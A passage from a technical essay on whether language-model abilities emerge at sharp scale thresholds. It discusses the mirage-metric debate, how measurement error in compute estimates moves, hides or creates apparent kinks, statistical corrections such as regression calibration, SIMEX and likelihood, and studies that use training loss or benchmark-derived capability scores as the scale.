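Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the ten-token example, a straight line through the three smallest models' exact-match scores predicts 5% for the largest model, while a straight line through their per-token accuracies predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.9, which gives the correct exact-match score of 34.9%. However, an error of 0.02 in per-token accuracy changes the forecast to 28%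 or 43%. Hu and colleagues' later results provide some of the evidence Wei was looking for, though only for small models and a short extrapolation.

His third reply is that smoothness on some tasks does not establish smoothness on all of them. The loss itself has a large kink on a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. On other BIG-Bench tasks, metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. These examples are stronger evidence than the appeal to exact correctness because they count directly against the first premise of the mirage argument. The kink in loss is the better example, since partial-credit metrics can still be nonlinear.

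Critics also argue that accuracy would look continuous if researchers trained models at enough sizes. Wei accepts that this may be true but replies that the rise would still be hard to forecast from the flat stretch before it. He adds that on some tasks performance falls over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Stretching the axis would not remove this pattern, although using a different metric could.

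Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that a sharp rise in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is not enough to infer a sharp change in the model. Wei shows that the choice of metric does not explain every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, likewise concludes that it explains some reported cases but not all.

### When a better metric removes the threshold

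In the ten-token example, scoring each token separately removes the threshold completely. Taking the tenth root of the exact-match scores would also remove it if those scores were precise. But with 100 questions, the typical scores of 0, 0, 3, 11 and 35 give estimated per-token accuracies of 0, 0, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The correction replaces a bend with a jump between the second and third models, because the root of zero is zero. One lucky answer from the smallest model would have raised its estimate from 0 to 0.63.

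Scoring the tokens directly is safer. If only the number of correct answers is available, an analyst can include the threshold in the curve for per-token accuracy, raise that curve to the tenth power and use the result to calculate how likely the observed counts are. The analyst can then treat a score of zero as evidence of a low success rate without assuming that the rate is exactly zero.

For GPT-3's three-digit addition, correcting for exact-match scoring moves the threshold but does not remove it. If every answer consisted of three independent digits, per-digit accuracy would be the cube root of the recorded score. That gives 11–21% for the six smallest models, 44% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 93% for the largest. The best-fitting kink moves from about 10 billion parameters to about 6 billion.

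A second check works without knowing the answer's length, L. According to the equation in the mirage argument, log(−log(accuracy)) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of model size rises, and changing L only shifts the line up or down. In GPT-3's addition scores, this quantity falls by about 0.2 per tenfold increase in size up to 6.7 billion parameters, and by about 2.2 beyond that. Hu and colleagues proved that combining several steps with different rates of improvement bends the line toward slower progress. They also found tasks where the quantity falls faster at larger sizes, as it does for GPT-3's addition.

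Smooth power-law improvement in each token, combined with exact-match scoring, therefore does not explain the addition results. There may still be no sharp corner, because per-token accuracy could follow a smooth curve that steepens at around 7 billion parameters, and only two of the eight models are larger than that.

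## How error in the scale measure moves, hides or creates a threshold

Random error in a model's test score moves its point up or down on the plot, and with enough models these errors average out of the fitted curve. Error in a model's recorded scale moves the point left or right, and adding more models does not remove its effect on the curve. It can flatten a line, round off a kink or bend a straight relation.

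Parameter counts and release dates are usually exact, so the problem hardly affects GPT-3's addition scores. It matters most for training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute behind GPT-4 or GPT-5. In its model database, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and that GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵, with an interval from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

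We can measure such errors on a logarithmic axis in decades, or factors of ten. If the errors are normally distributed on that axis, a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.22 decades for GPT-4 and 0.30 for GPT-5. If the errors are also independent, there is about an 11% chance that GPT-4 took more compute to train than GPT-5.

The slope between the two models is correspondingly uncertain. A table of ECI scores that Epoch AI published around the end of 2025 lists GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150. By the central estimates, GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, which makes the slope 53 points per tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-5 took ten times as much, which is within the intervals, the slope is 24 points.

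### Classical and Berkson error

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error in the variable on the horizontal axis. In both, x is the true scale, w is the recorded scale and u is the error.

- **Classical error:** w = x + u, where u is independent of the true scale x. An outsider who multiplies a rough chip count by a rough training time makes errors of this kind.
- **Berkson error:** x = w + u, where u is independent of the recorded scale w. This happens when an analyst gives every model in a class the same typical figure and the true values scatter around it.

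*Estimation in the Cox Survival Regression Model with Covariate Measurement Error* (Agami, Zucker and Spiegelman, 2019) describes a health study whose measurement error is largely of the Berkson type. The study's researchers assigned each nurse an air pollution level based on where she lived, so nurses in the same area shared one value although their true exposures differed.

Classical error flattens a straight line. Suppose y = a + bx + noise. The least-squares slope of y on w is their covariance divided by the variance of w. Since u is unrelated to x and to the noise, the covariance is b·var(x), so

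fitted slope = b·var(x)/(var(x) + var(u)) = λb,

where λ is the reliability ratio. The models with the highest recorded compute include a disproportionate number whose compute was overestimated. Their scores are lower than their recorded compute would suggest, which pulls down the right-hand end of the line. The opposite happens at the left-hand end.

Error in measured compute flattens the estimated slope more when the models span a narrower range of scale. If true compute has a standard deviation of 1 decade and the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 decades, λ is 0.92, and a true slope of 20 points per decade is estimated as 18.3. Among frontier models alone, true compute might have a standard deviation of 0.5 decades. The same error then gives a λ of 0.74 and an estimated slope of 14.7.

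Berkson error adds scatter but does not flatten the line. Given w, the average of x is w, so the average of y is a + bw.

Compute estimates may have either kind of error. If a researcher reports a raw calculation from noisy inputs, the error is classical. If the researcher reports a well-calibrated best guess, having already adjusted implausible results toward typical values, the error is closer to Berkson. Databases probably contain both. This matters because correcting Berkson error as if it were classical would make the slope too steep.

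### A kink turns into a bend

Both kinds of error make a sharp change in slope look gradual. A model recorded just below the threshold may really be above it, so its capability may already reflect the steeper slope.

Suppose that a model's true scale, given its recorded scale w, is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. Under Berkson error, m = w and τ is the standard deviation of the error. Under classical error, if true scales are normally distributed across models with mean μ, then m = μ + λ(w − μ) and τ² = λ·var(u).

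The hinge term for the true scale is max(0, x − ψ). To find its average, write x as m + τZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and let z = (m − ψ)/τ. The term then equals τ·max(0, z + Z). It is positive when Z exceeds −z, which has probability Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution below z. Over that region, z contributes zΦ(z) to the average and Z contributes φ(z), the height of the bell curve at z. Multiplying by τ gives

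average hinge term = (m − ψ)Φ(z) + τφ(z).

At the threshold, m equals ψ, so the first part is zero and 0.4τ remains. The next table uses τ = 0.3 decades, a flat line before the threshold, and a slope change of 20 points per decade.

| Expected true scale relative to the threshold | Height of the true hinge | Average height observed | Share of the slope change reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 decades below | 0 | 0.05 | 2% |
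| 0.3 decades below | 0 | 0.5 | 16% |
| At the threshold | 0 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 decades above | 6 | 6.5 | 84% |
| 0.6 decades above | 12 | 12.05 | 98% |

The slope of the rounded curve is 20·Φ(z), so it rises from 5% to 95% of its final value as m increases by 3.29τ, or about one decade when τ is 0.3. In the equation from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a bend this wide corresponds to a sharpness constant f of about 0.4. Data from more models would give a more precise estimate of the bend but would not make it sharper.

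A hinge fitted to a rounded curve also understates the change of slope. Under classical error, rounding adds to the loss from flattening. For normal data with the threshold at the mean, the share of the slope change that survives is

ρ·(ρ·arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²) − 1)/(π/2 − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between true and recorded scale, or √λ. The last column of the next table comes from simulations in Agami, Zucker and Spiegelman (2018), in *Cox Model with Covariate Measurement Error and Unknown Changepoint*. They used a Cox model, which relates a person's characteristics to the risk of an event such as death. Each simulated study had 3,000 people, half of whom experienced the event.

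| Reliability ratio | Slope of a straight line that survives | Slope change that survives (formula) | Slope change that survives (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 92% | 86% | |
| 0.74 | 74% | 60% | |
| 0.64 | 64% | 48% | 44% |
| 0.36 | 36% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.16 | 16% | 6% | 6% |

The formula is for ordinary regression, so the close agreement suggests that the loss has little to do with the Cox model.

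Error in the scale measure can therefore hide a real threshold. At a reliability ratio of 0.74, only 60% of the slope change survives, and detecting it would take 2.8 times as many models. The error also adds scatter, roughly doubling the variance if scores rise by about 20 points per decade and already scatter by 5 points around the curve. With both effects, the analyst needs nearly six times as many models.

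### Where the threshold appears to be

If every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the apparent threshold is too high by that factor and the slopes do not change. Independent errors push the apparent threshold in two directions, so their effect is less obvious.

Flattening moves the bend away from the average model. The bend is centered where m equals ψ, which is at μ + (ψ − μ)/λ on the recorded axis. With λ at 0.74, a threshold one decade above the average appears 1.36 decades above it.

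When error rounds off the bend, the fitted kink usually moves back toward the middle. As the bend widens, it looks more like a parabola, and if the data are evenly spaced, the best-fitting kink for a parabola is in the middle. The table shows the combined effect in simulations by Agami and colleagues. It gives the median threshold estimate when the analyst ignores the error, in standard deviations of true scale from the mean.

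| True threshold | No error | λ = 0.64 | λ = 0.36 | λ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.52 | −0.06 |

The effects almost cancel at a λ of 0.64 for the two thresholds nearer the mean. With more error, the estimates fall near the middle wherever the true threshold is, probably in part because so little of the slope change remains.

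*Segmented regression with errors in predictors* (Küchenhoff and Carroll, 1997) examines models in which exposure has no effect until a threshold. In most of the cases it considers, ignoring measurement error in exposure leads to an estimate below the true threshold, even with unlimited data. One simple explanation is that the error rounds off the bend, which raises the curve just before the threshold. A fitted curve that must stay flat until its threshold can match this only by starting to rise too early.

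### A kink created by unequal error

Compute estimates are more accurate for some models than for others, and this difference alone can create a kink. Developers of open models often publish enough detail to calculate compute accurately, while estimates for closed models may depend on guesses.

Suppose performance rises by 20 points per decade of true compute throughout. Two groups of models each have a standard deviation of 0.5 decades in true compute, and the second group's models use more compute on average. The measurement error in compute is classical, with a standard deviation of 0.3 decades in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

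| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scale | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the error | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reliability ratio | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Fitted slope, points per decade | 14.7 | 19.2 |

The slope appears to rise by 31%. Testing more models would only make this false change more statistically significant. If the second group had the larger error instead, the slope would appear to fall by 24%. That case may be more realistic when developers disclose the least about their newest models.

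The two fitted lines also fail to meet, because the error flattens each one around its own group's average. If the averages are two decades apart, the second line is 6 points above the first at the midpoint. A test for a gap could therefore also report a jump, although the true relation is one unbroken line. Forcing the lines to meet at the midpoint does not help much. The slopes become about 16.7 and 21.9, still 31% apart, and the second is now steeper than the true slope.

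Berkson error would not create this kink, because each group's line would keep its true slope.

Replacing compute with an estimated index of general ability does not avoid the problem. In Epoch AI's table, the score intervals are 18 points wide for GPT-4 and 19 for Claude 2, but 5 for o3 and 3 for GPT-5.1. If an analyst plotted scores on another test against this index, classical and independent errors in the index would flatten the line more among the older models, so progress on that test would appear to accelerate among the newer ones. The actual errors are partly shared between models, which makes the size of the effect hard to predict.

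The bootstrap threshold test described earlier does not protect against this either, because it simulates scores from a straight line in the recorded scale, while the real relation between scores and recorded scale is bent.

Measurement error can also mislead threshold tests for time series. *Testing for threshold regulation in presence of measurement error* (Chan, Giannerini and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a wandering series, such as an exchange rate, starts to return toward normal once it passes some level. Many tests compare this with a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a fresh shock. But when a random walk is recorded with error, a value that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that the false-positive rates of existing tests were sometimes so far off that using the tests in practice was questionable.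 Their own test includes measurement error in the model without a threshold.

### Unevenly spread models

Classical error flattens a straight line uniformly only if true scales follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, it can bend the line even if every model has the same error variance.

For normal errors, the expected true scale given the record is

m = w + var(u)·(slope of log f at w),

where f is the density of the recorded values. For normal data, log f is a parabola, so its slope is a straight line and m is too. With any other distribution, m curves.

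Suppose models are spread evenly over four decades of compute and the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 decades. In the interior, f is flat, so m equals w and the line keeps its true slope. A model recorded exactly at the lower end is on average 0.24 decades larger than recorded, because the range contains no smaller models. The slope there is 36% of the true slope, rising to 89% at 0.6 decades inside the range and to over 99% at one decade. The slope flattens in the same way towards the upper end. An analyst would therefore see an acceleration if they looked only at the lower part of the range, or a slowdown if they looked only at the upper part.

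Clusters of model sizes have a stronger effect. If developers train models at only two sizes, differences in recorded compute within each cluster are mostly error. Performance then seems to stay flat within each cluster and rise only between them, much like a jump.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores for some models in its database. If an analyst plots performance against these estimates, both axes partly measure benchmark performance.

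Let e be the amount by which a model scores above or below the true line. If e is correlated with the error u in recorded scale, the fitted slope becomes

λb + cov(e, u)/var(w).

The second term is new. A model that scores unusually well for its compute gets a compute estimate that is too high, so the covariance is positive and offsets the flattening.

In the extreme case, the analyst calculates compute by reading each score off an old trend line. With a true slope of 20 and a scatter of 6 points, the compute error has a standard deviation of 6/20, or 0.3 decades. If true compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 decades, this error alone would flatten the slope to 14.7, but its correlation with the scatter in scores adds back 5.3, restoring it to exactly 20. Every model falls exactly on the line because the fit only reproduces the line the analyst started with.

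If one group of models has independent errors of 0.3 decades and the next has compute inferred in this way, the fitted slopes are 14.7 and 20. The slope appears to increase by 36%, even though the true relation is a straight line.

Inferring a model's compute from its benchmark score can also hide a real threshold. Suppose the slope rises from 20 to 30 points per decade (tenfold increase) of compute at some threshold. A model one decade above the threshold scores 30 points more than a model at the threshold, but the old slope implies that it used 1.5 decades more compute. Because its compute is overestimated, the fitted slope stays at 20 and the change in slope doesn't appear. Inferring compute from one benchmark and plotting scores on another reduces the problem but does not remove it, because models that do unusually well on one benchmark often do well on others. It is safer to leave out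 models with inferred compute when looking for a threshold.

### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each recorded scale with the best estimate of the true one. For classical error it has four steps:

1. Estimate the error variance from outside information, such as repeated measurements.
2. Subtract it from the variance of the recorded values to get the variance of true scale, and calculate λ.
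3. Replace each recorded value w with m = μ + λ(w − μ).
4. Fit the hinge to the new values.

If the average model has 10²⁴ operations and λ is 0.74, a model recorded at 10²⁵ moves to 10^24.74, or about 5.5 × 10²⁴.

This restores the true slope of a straight line, but it is not enough for a hinge, because max(0, m − ψ) still has a sharp corner while the average relation is rounded. Agami and colleagues therefore proposed a second version that replaces the hinge term with the rounded formula derived above. They also tested both versions in ordinary linear regression with a known threshold and 1,500 observations. The second version did better at every threshold and level of error they tried.

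Simple calibration can even make the estimate of the threshold worse, because it only rescales the horizontal axis and the best-fitting kink moves with the axis. In the simulations where the threshold had to be estimated, its true value was 0.67, λ was 0.64 and the uncorrected estimate was 0.65. Multiplying that estimate by λ gives 0.42, which is what Agami and colleagues obtained from simple calibration. The correction removed the flattening that had pushed the estimate outward, but left the rounding that pulled it inward.

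### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, measures the damage done by adding even more error, then works backward:

1. Add random noise to the recorded scales, with a variance equal to some multiple ζ of the original error variance.
2. Refit the hinge, repeat with fresh noise many times, and average the estimates.
3. Do the same for several values of ζ, such as 1 and 2.
4. Fit a curve to the average estimates as a function of ζ.
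5. Extend that curve to ζ = −1, where the total error variance would be zero.

In the frontier example, the true slope is 20. The expected estimate is 14.7 with no added noise, 11.6 at ζ = 1 and 9.6 at ζ = 2. Extrapolating to ζ = −1 gives 18.8 with a parabola fitted to these three values and 17.1 with a straight line. Both are closer to 20 than 14.7 is, but still too low, and the result depends on the choice of curve.

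Thresholds make SIMEX's extrapolation harder. As noise increases, most of the slope change disappears and the estimated threshold drifts or jumps, so there may be no smooth trend to extend. SIMEX performed poorly in Agami and colleagues' simulations with a known threshold, and they suggested that the corner itself might be the reason. They could not use SIMEX on the air-pollution data because the method assumes classical error.

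### Maximum likelihood

A third approach models the true scales and the errors together:

1. Choose a distribution for true scale, such as the normal, and one for the error.
2. For each model, consider every possible true scale. Multiply the probability of that scale by the probability of the recorded scale and of the observed score if it were true.
3. Add up these products over all possible true scales. The total is the likelihood of that model's data.
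4. Multiply the likelihoods of all the models together.
5. Find the threshold, slopes and other unknowns that make the result as large as possible.

The calculation handles rounding automatically because it gives weight to true scales on both sides of the threshold. It also uses the observed score as evidence about the true scale, so a score well above the score predicted from the recorded scale makes a larger true scale more likely.

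Rankothgedara and Choudhary, in *A Segmented Measurement Error Model*, developed this approach for comparing two laboratory tests that both contain error. If b is the true value, their model is

Y₁ = b + e₁

Y₂ = β₀ + β₁b + β₂·max(0, b − ψ) + e₂,

where b and both errors are normal and independent. For AI, Y₁ would be recorded compute and Y₂ the performance score.

Such a model needs an extra assumption. Without a kink, normally distributed data give only five quantities to fit (two means, two variances and one covariance), but the straight-line model has six unknowns: the mean and variance of the true value, the intercept, the slope and the two error variances. A steep line with a lot of horizontal error can therefore fit exactly as well as a flatter line with little, however large the sample. Rankothgedara and Choudhary assume that the two error variances are equal. That can be reasonable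 for two tests of the same substance in the same units, but it makes no sense when compute is measured in factors of ten and performance in points. An analyst of AI capability would have to get the error variance of compute, or the ratio of the two error variances, from another source.

The estimation algorithm treats the true values as missing data. It alternates between calculating what the current parameters imply about each true value and updating the parameters. The bootstrap test for a threshold works like the one for ordinary regression, except that it simulates both measurements from a fitted straight-line model with error on both axes and compares improvements in likelihood instead of RSS.

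In simulations with 30, 50 and 100 pairs, this test had a false-positive rate of 3.4–6.4%, compared with the intended 5%. A chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom gave 4.0–7.6%, and one with three gave 1.2–3.8%. Confidence intervals for the threshold were less accurate. With 30 pairs, standard 95% intervals contained the true threshold 83% of the time and bootstrap intervals 87%. With 100 pairs, the figures were 91% and 94%.

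These results are encouraging for small samples, but the measurement error was tiny. Rankothgedara and Choudhary based their settings on a real dataset with a reliability ratio above 0.99, so the results provide little evidence about compute estimates with a ratio of 0.74.

That dataset compared two tests for digoxin, a heart drug, on 134 samples. The estimated slope rises from 0.46 to 0.94 at a threshold of −0.71 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to −0.52, and the bootstrap p-value is practically zero. Yet removing two outliers moves the estimated threshold to −1.13, well outside the interval, even though the evidence for a kink is clear and the measurement error is very small.

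### How the corrections compare

Regression calibration and SIMEX give similar results for a straight line. Küchenhoff and Carroll found that they behave quite differently for a threshold, where regression calibration usually has more bias but less variance. Maximum likelihood did much better than either when its assumptions were correct. In one simulation, methods that do not assume a distribution for true scale gave estimates up to 25 times as variable as those from maximum likelihood.

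The next table gives a direct comparison from the 2018 simulations by Agami and colleagues, for a true threshold of 0.67 when the analyst knows the error variance. The likelihood method is a version adapted to survival data.

| Method | Slope change recovered, λ = 0.64 | Estimated threshold, λ = 0.64 | Slope change recovered, λ = 0.36 | Estimated threshold, λ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42% | 0.65 | 18% | 0.49 |
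| Simple regression calibration | 66% | 0.42 | 50% | 0.18 |
| Calibration with the rounded hinge | 92% | 0.62 | 89% | 0.48 |
| SIMEX | 48% | 0.47 | 19% | 0.27 |
| Likelihood | 107% | 0.70 | 106% | 0.43 |

Rounded calibration and the likelihood method recover most of the slope change even with severe error. None of the corrections estimates the threshold much better than the uncorrected analysis does, and with severe error they all estimate it slightly or considerably worse. Agami and colleagues report that the uncorrected threshold estimate was better than the one from rounded calibration in most of their cases. Correcting for error may therefore be useful for estimating the slopes, but it is unlikely to help locate the threshold.

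These good results for the slope change depend on the distribution of true scale. In the study with a known threshold, Agami and colleagues simulated data with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution and found little difference. With much heavier tails or a skewed distribution, the methods they tested that assume normality did noticeably worse. Compute is unlikely to be normally distributed in a sample that mixes many small open models with a few very large ones.

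Correcting for error also makes estimates more variable. These comparisons used 3,000 observations, and with 20 AI models the loss of precision could easily be larger than the gain from removing bias.

It may be possible to test whether a threshold exists without fitting one. Ma (2011), in *Testing Change-Point in Logistic Models with Covariate Measurement Error*, points out that a single slope is straightforward to estimate under measurement error, while a model with a change-point is harder to estimate. But any test still needs enough data, and Gössl and Küchenhoff, who studied thresholds for the effects of toxic substances, note that only huge datasets can distinguish no effect from a small one.

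### The error variance has to come from outside

All these methods need to know how large the error is, which usually cannot be estimated from the scores and recorded scales. Medical researchers estimate it in two main ways. The first is to measure some people twice and take half the variance of the differences as the error variance. Agami and colleagues assumed a separate study of 500 people with two measurements each. The second is to obtain accurate values for a small group and compare them with the ordinary records. Staudenmayer and Spiegelman (2002), in *Segmented Regression in the Presence of Covariate Measurement Error*, studied bias in the estimated threshold when a validation study of this kind accompanies the main one.

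Two teams could independently estimate the training compute of the same models and use the differences between their estimates to gauge the error. But if both relied on the same rumor about the number of chips, they would share that error and the differences would understate it. A better check would be to estimate compute for models whose compute is published, using only the kind of evidence available for closed models, and then compare the estimates with the published figures. The result would still be uncertain for closed models, because developers who publish such details may differ from those who do not.

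The assumed size of the error can determine the result. In the example of unequal error, the fitted slopes were 14.7 for the first group and 19.2 for the second. Correcting the second group for its true error of 0.1 decades gives a slope of 20. The next table shows how the result changes with the analyst's guess at the first group's error, which is really 0.3 decades.

| Assumed error in the first group, decades | Corrected slope, first group | Corrected slope, second group | Apparent change |
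|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 20 | +36% |
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 20 | +20% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 0.4 | 27.8 | 20 | −28% |

Correcting both groups for an assumed error of 0.3 decades would make the false kink larger. The first slope would be correct at 20, but the second would rise to 29.4, so the apparent acceleration would be 47% instead of the 31% in the uncorrected data.

Correcting for error in the scale measure can also make a smooth bend look like a kink. A true kink measured with an error of 0.3 decades looks almost the same as a real bend about one decade wide measured without error. If the bend is real but the analyst assumes an error of 0.3 decades, the likelihood method will produce a sharp threshold, because the assumed error accounts for the roundness. A published threshold that depends on such a correction should therefore come with results for several plausible error sizes,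 including zero.

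## Thresholds claimed against model size, compute and training loss

Correcting for error in the scale measure requires knowing how large the error is, and analysts often don't. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a better scale measure or by training the models themselves, and several studies of emergent abilities have done one or the other since 2024. Most of the models in these studies date from before 2025 and are now outdated. Most of the tests are also too easy for current models, so the results are useful for studying the shapes of the curves but not for judging what AI can do now.

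### Training loss in place of size

A small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less, so parameter count alone does not show how much a model has learned. Training loss reflects both model size and the amount of training text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same mixture of English and Chinese text, so the models' losses were directly comparable.

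Du and colleagues trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5–3 trillion tokens each. They tested a checkpoint (saved copy) about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33–500 billion tokens.

Du and colleagues plotted scores on 12 tests against training loss. On eight of them, scores improved from the start as loss fell, and models of different sizes followed the same curve. When they plotted scores against compute instead, models of different sizes followed different curves. On the other four tests, which were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They then climbed gradually, so the slope changed at that point but the scores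 did not jump.

Du and colleagues adapt the definition of an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues, replacing larger size with lower loss. With the amount of training text fixed, the two definitions are linked by a formula for loss as a function of parameters N:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. A threshold at a loss of η then corresponds to a model size of N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α). This conversion is smooth, so it preserves a true corner, but it magnifies small errors. If L∞ were 1.7 and α were 0.3, thresholds of 2.15 and 2.25 would differ almost twofold in model size, and Du and colleagues give their threshold only as "about 2.2".

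The kink on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues measured the average probability of the correct option, which stayed at the level of guessing until the same loss, so it does not come from scoring answers as right or wrong. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A model must score below 0.75 to beat guessing, and models did so only after the threshold.

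Du and colleagues make the same objection to the Brier-score results in the mirage paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. They suspect that the paper divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth improvement among smaller models mostly reflects less overconfidence.

The evidence for the threshold itself has weaknesses. The 28 smaller models all stayed near chance on the four tests, so the evidence for a rise comes from about 200 checkpoints in just three training runs. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so 200 of them provide much less information than 200 separate models. Wu and Lo also found that an average over all questions can stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions, and using a continuous metric does not rule this out.

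Loss has almost no measurement error within this experiment, but the error is serious when comparing models from different developers. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.5 per character. If the first model's tokenizer averages 4 characters per token and the second's averages 4.4, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.2. The first model appears well past the threshold and the second just at it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training texts or tokenizers are not comparable, and suggest testing all models on one public text and adjusting for vocabulary.

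### A capability score built from other tests

Benchmark scores can also serve as the scale for models from many developers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. (A base model has had no further training to follow instructions or chat.) They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted averages that capture most of the differences between models. Three averages captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.

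Within each family, the first average rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9), but some families got more capability from the same compute. The three averages S₁, S₂ and S₃ can therefore replace compute as the scale measure:

log-odds of success = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃.

This makes accuracy a sigmoid, with no threshold. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to four tasks on Wei's list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the word and Persian tasks, they used the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) to predict the accuracy of the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the 47 models already had near-perfect accuracy.

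The curves predicted the stronger models' performance well, and much better than curves based on compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were still accurate. This is a stronger test than most in this field, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that did not yet exist.

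Ruan and colleagues' work is good evidence that these abilities were predictable, but weaker evidence that they had no threshold. They chose the sigmoid in advance, and for these tasks they report comparing scale measures but not comparing a sigmoid with a hinge.

A kink can also disappear when a task is plotted against a score built from benchmarks. The capability score includes MMLU and GSM8K, which both have kinks in Du and colleagues' data. If a task's slope and the score's slope both double at the same training loss, the task rises in a straight line against the score. A task that is flat before the threshold keeps its kink, but its slope afterwards is gentler. Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of the score for the arithmetic tasks because it overlapped with them.

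The capability score also has errors. Luck on particular questions is probably a minor one, because the 77 models range from near chance to the best open models of the time. Errors that affect both the score and the task result are more serious. For example, a model trained on exam-style questions may do unusually well on several benchmarks at once, which raises both its capability score and its task result. Ruan and colleagues say their method does not account for leaked test questions or differences within model families.

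### Why a threshold and a sigmoid can both fit

The two studies examined different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both descriptions could fit even a single task, because the lower end of a sigmoid is almost flat.

Suppose the share of MMLU questions that a model can answer without guessing follows a sigmoid in training loss. The share is 20% at a loss of 2.0, and its log-odds fall by 1 for each 0.1 increase in loss. The model guesses on the rest, with a 25% chance of being right. The last two columns divide the gain over chance by the standard error for the number of questions that Du and colleagues used (14,042 on MMLU and 1,346 on C-Eval).

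| Training loss | Questions known | Expected score | Standard errors above chance, MMLU | Standard errors above chance, C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.5% | 25.3% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2.3 | 1.2% | 25.9% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.2 | 3.3% | 27.5% | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 2.1 | 8.4% | 31.3% | 17 | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | 20% | 40.0% | 41 | 13 |

This sigmoid has no threshold, but on a chart it would seem to take off at a loss of around 2.2. Measuring the probability of the correct option does not help, because a model that puts all its probability on the correct option for 1% of questions and splits it evenly among the options for the rest also averages about 26%. MMLU has enough questions to distinguish the sigmoid from a flat line at losses of 2.3 and above, but only with a formal test on several independent models.

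A smooth curve can also look like a jump when few models are tested. If log-odds rise by 3 for each tenfold increase in effective compute, five models spaced a factor of ten apart in compute might score 0%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 100%. With 77 models, the same curve is visibly S-shaped.

The claims about prediction are also compatible. Du and colleagues argue that nobody can forecast an emergent ability by extrapolating from models with higher loss, which all perform at chance. Ruan and colleagues forecast emergent abilities using some models that performed slightly above chance, where a sigmoid's position and slope first become measurable.

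### Practice on the test task

Even an accurate compute figure can mislead, because developers differ in how much they prepare models for the kind of question on a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this preparation "training on the test task". It differs from cheating because the model practices the type of question, not the actual test questions.

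"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, then fitted a hinge that stays flat at chance until a threshold in log compute and then rises. The fit also included an indicator for models trained after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe training on the test task in their technical reports. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

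Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on relevant examples. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. They also recreated a gap of similar size by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

If practice is more common among larger models, mixing models with and without it can create a kink, as in the earlier example with reasoning models. If the share of newer models rose steadily from none to all over a hundredfold increase in compute, their 19-point advantage on GSM8K would raise the average slope by 9.5 points per tenfold increase. The label for newer models corrects for this only if it identifies which models had practice, and release date is a rough substitute for that.

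Extra training also moves the threshold for a fixed set of models. The next table covers the older models on MMLU at successive stages of that training. The last column shows how well a straight line fits.

| Practice examples | Threshold, operations | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
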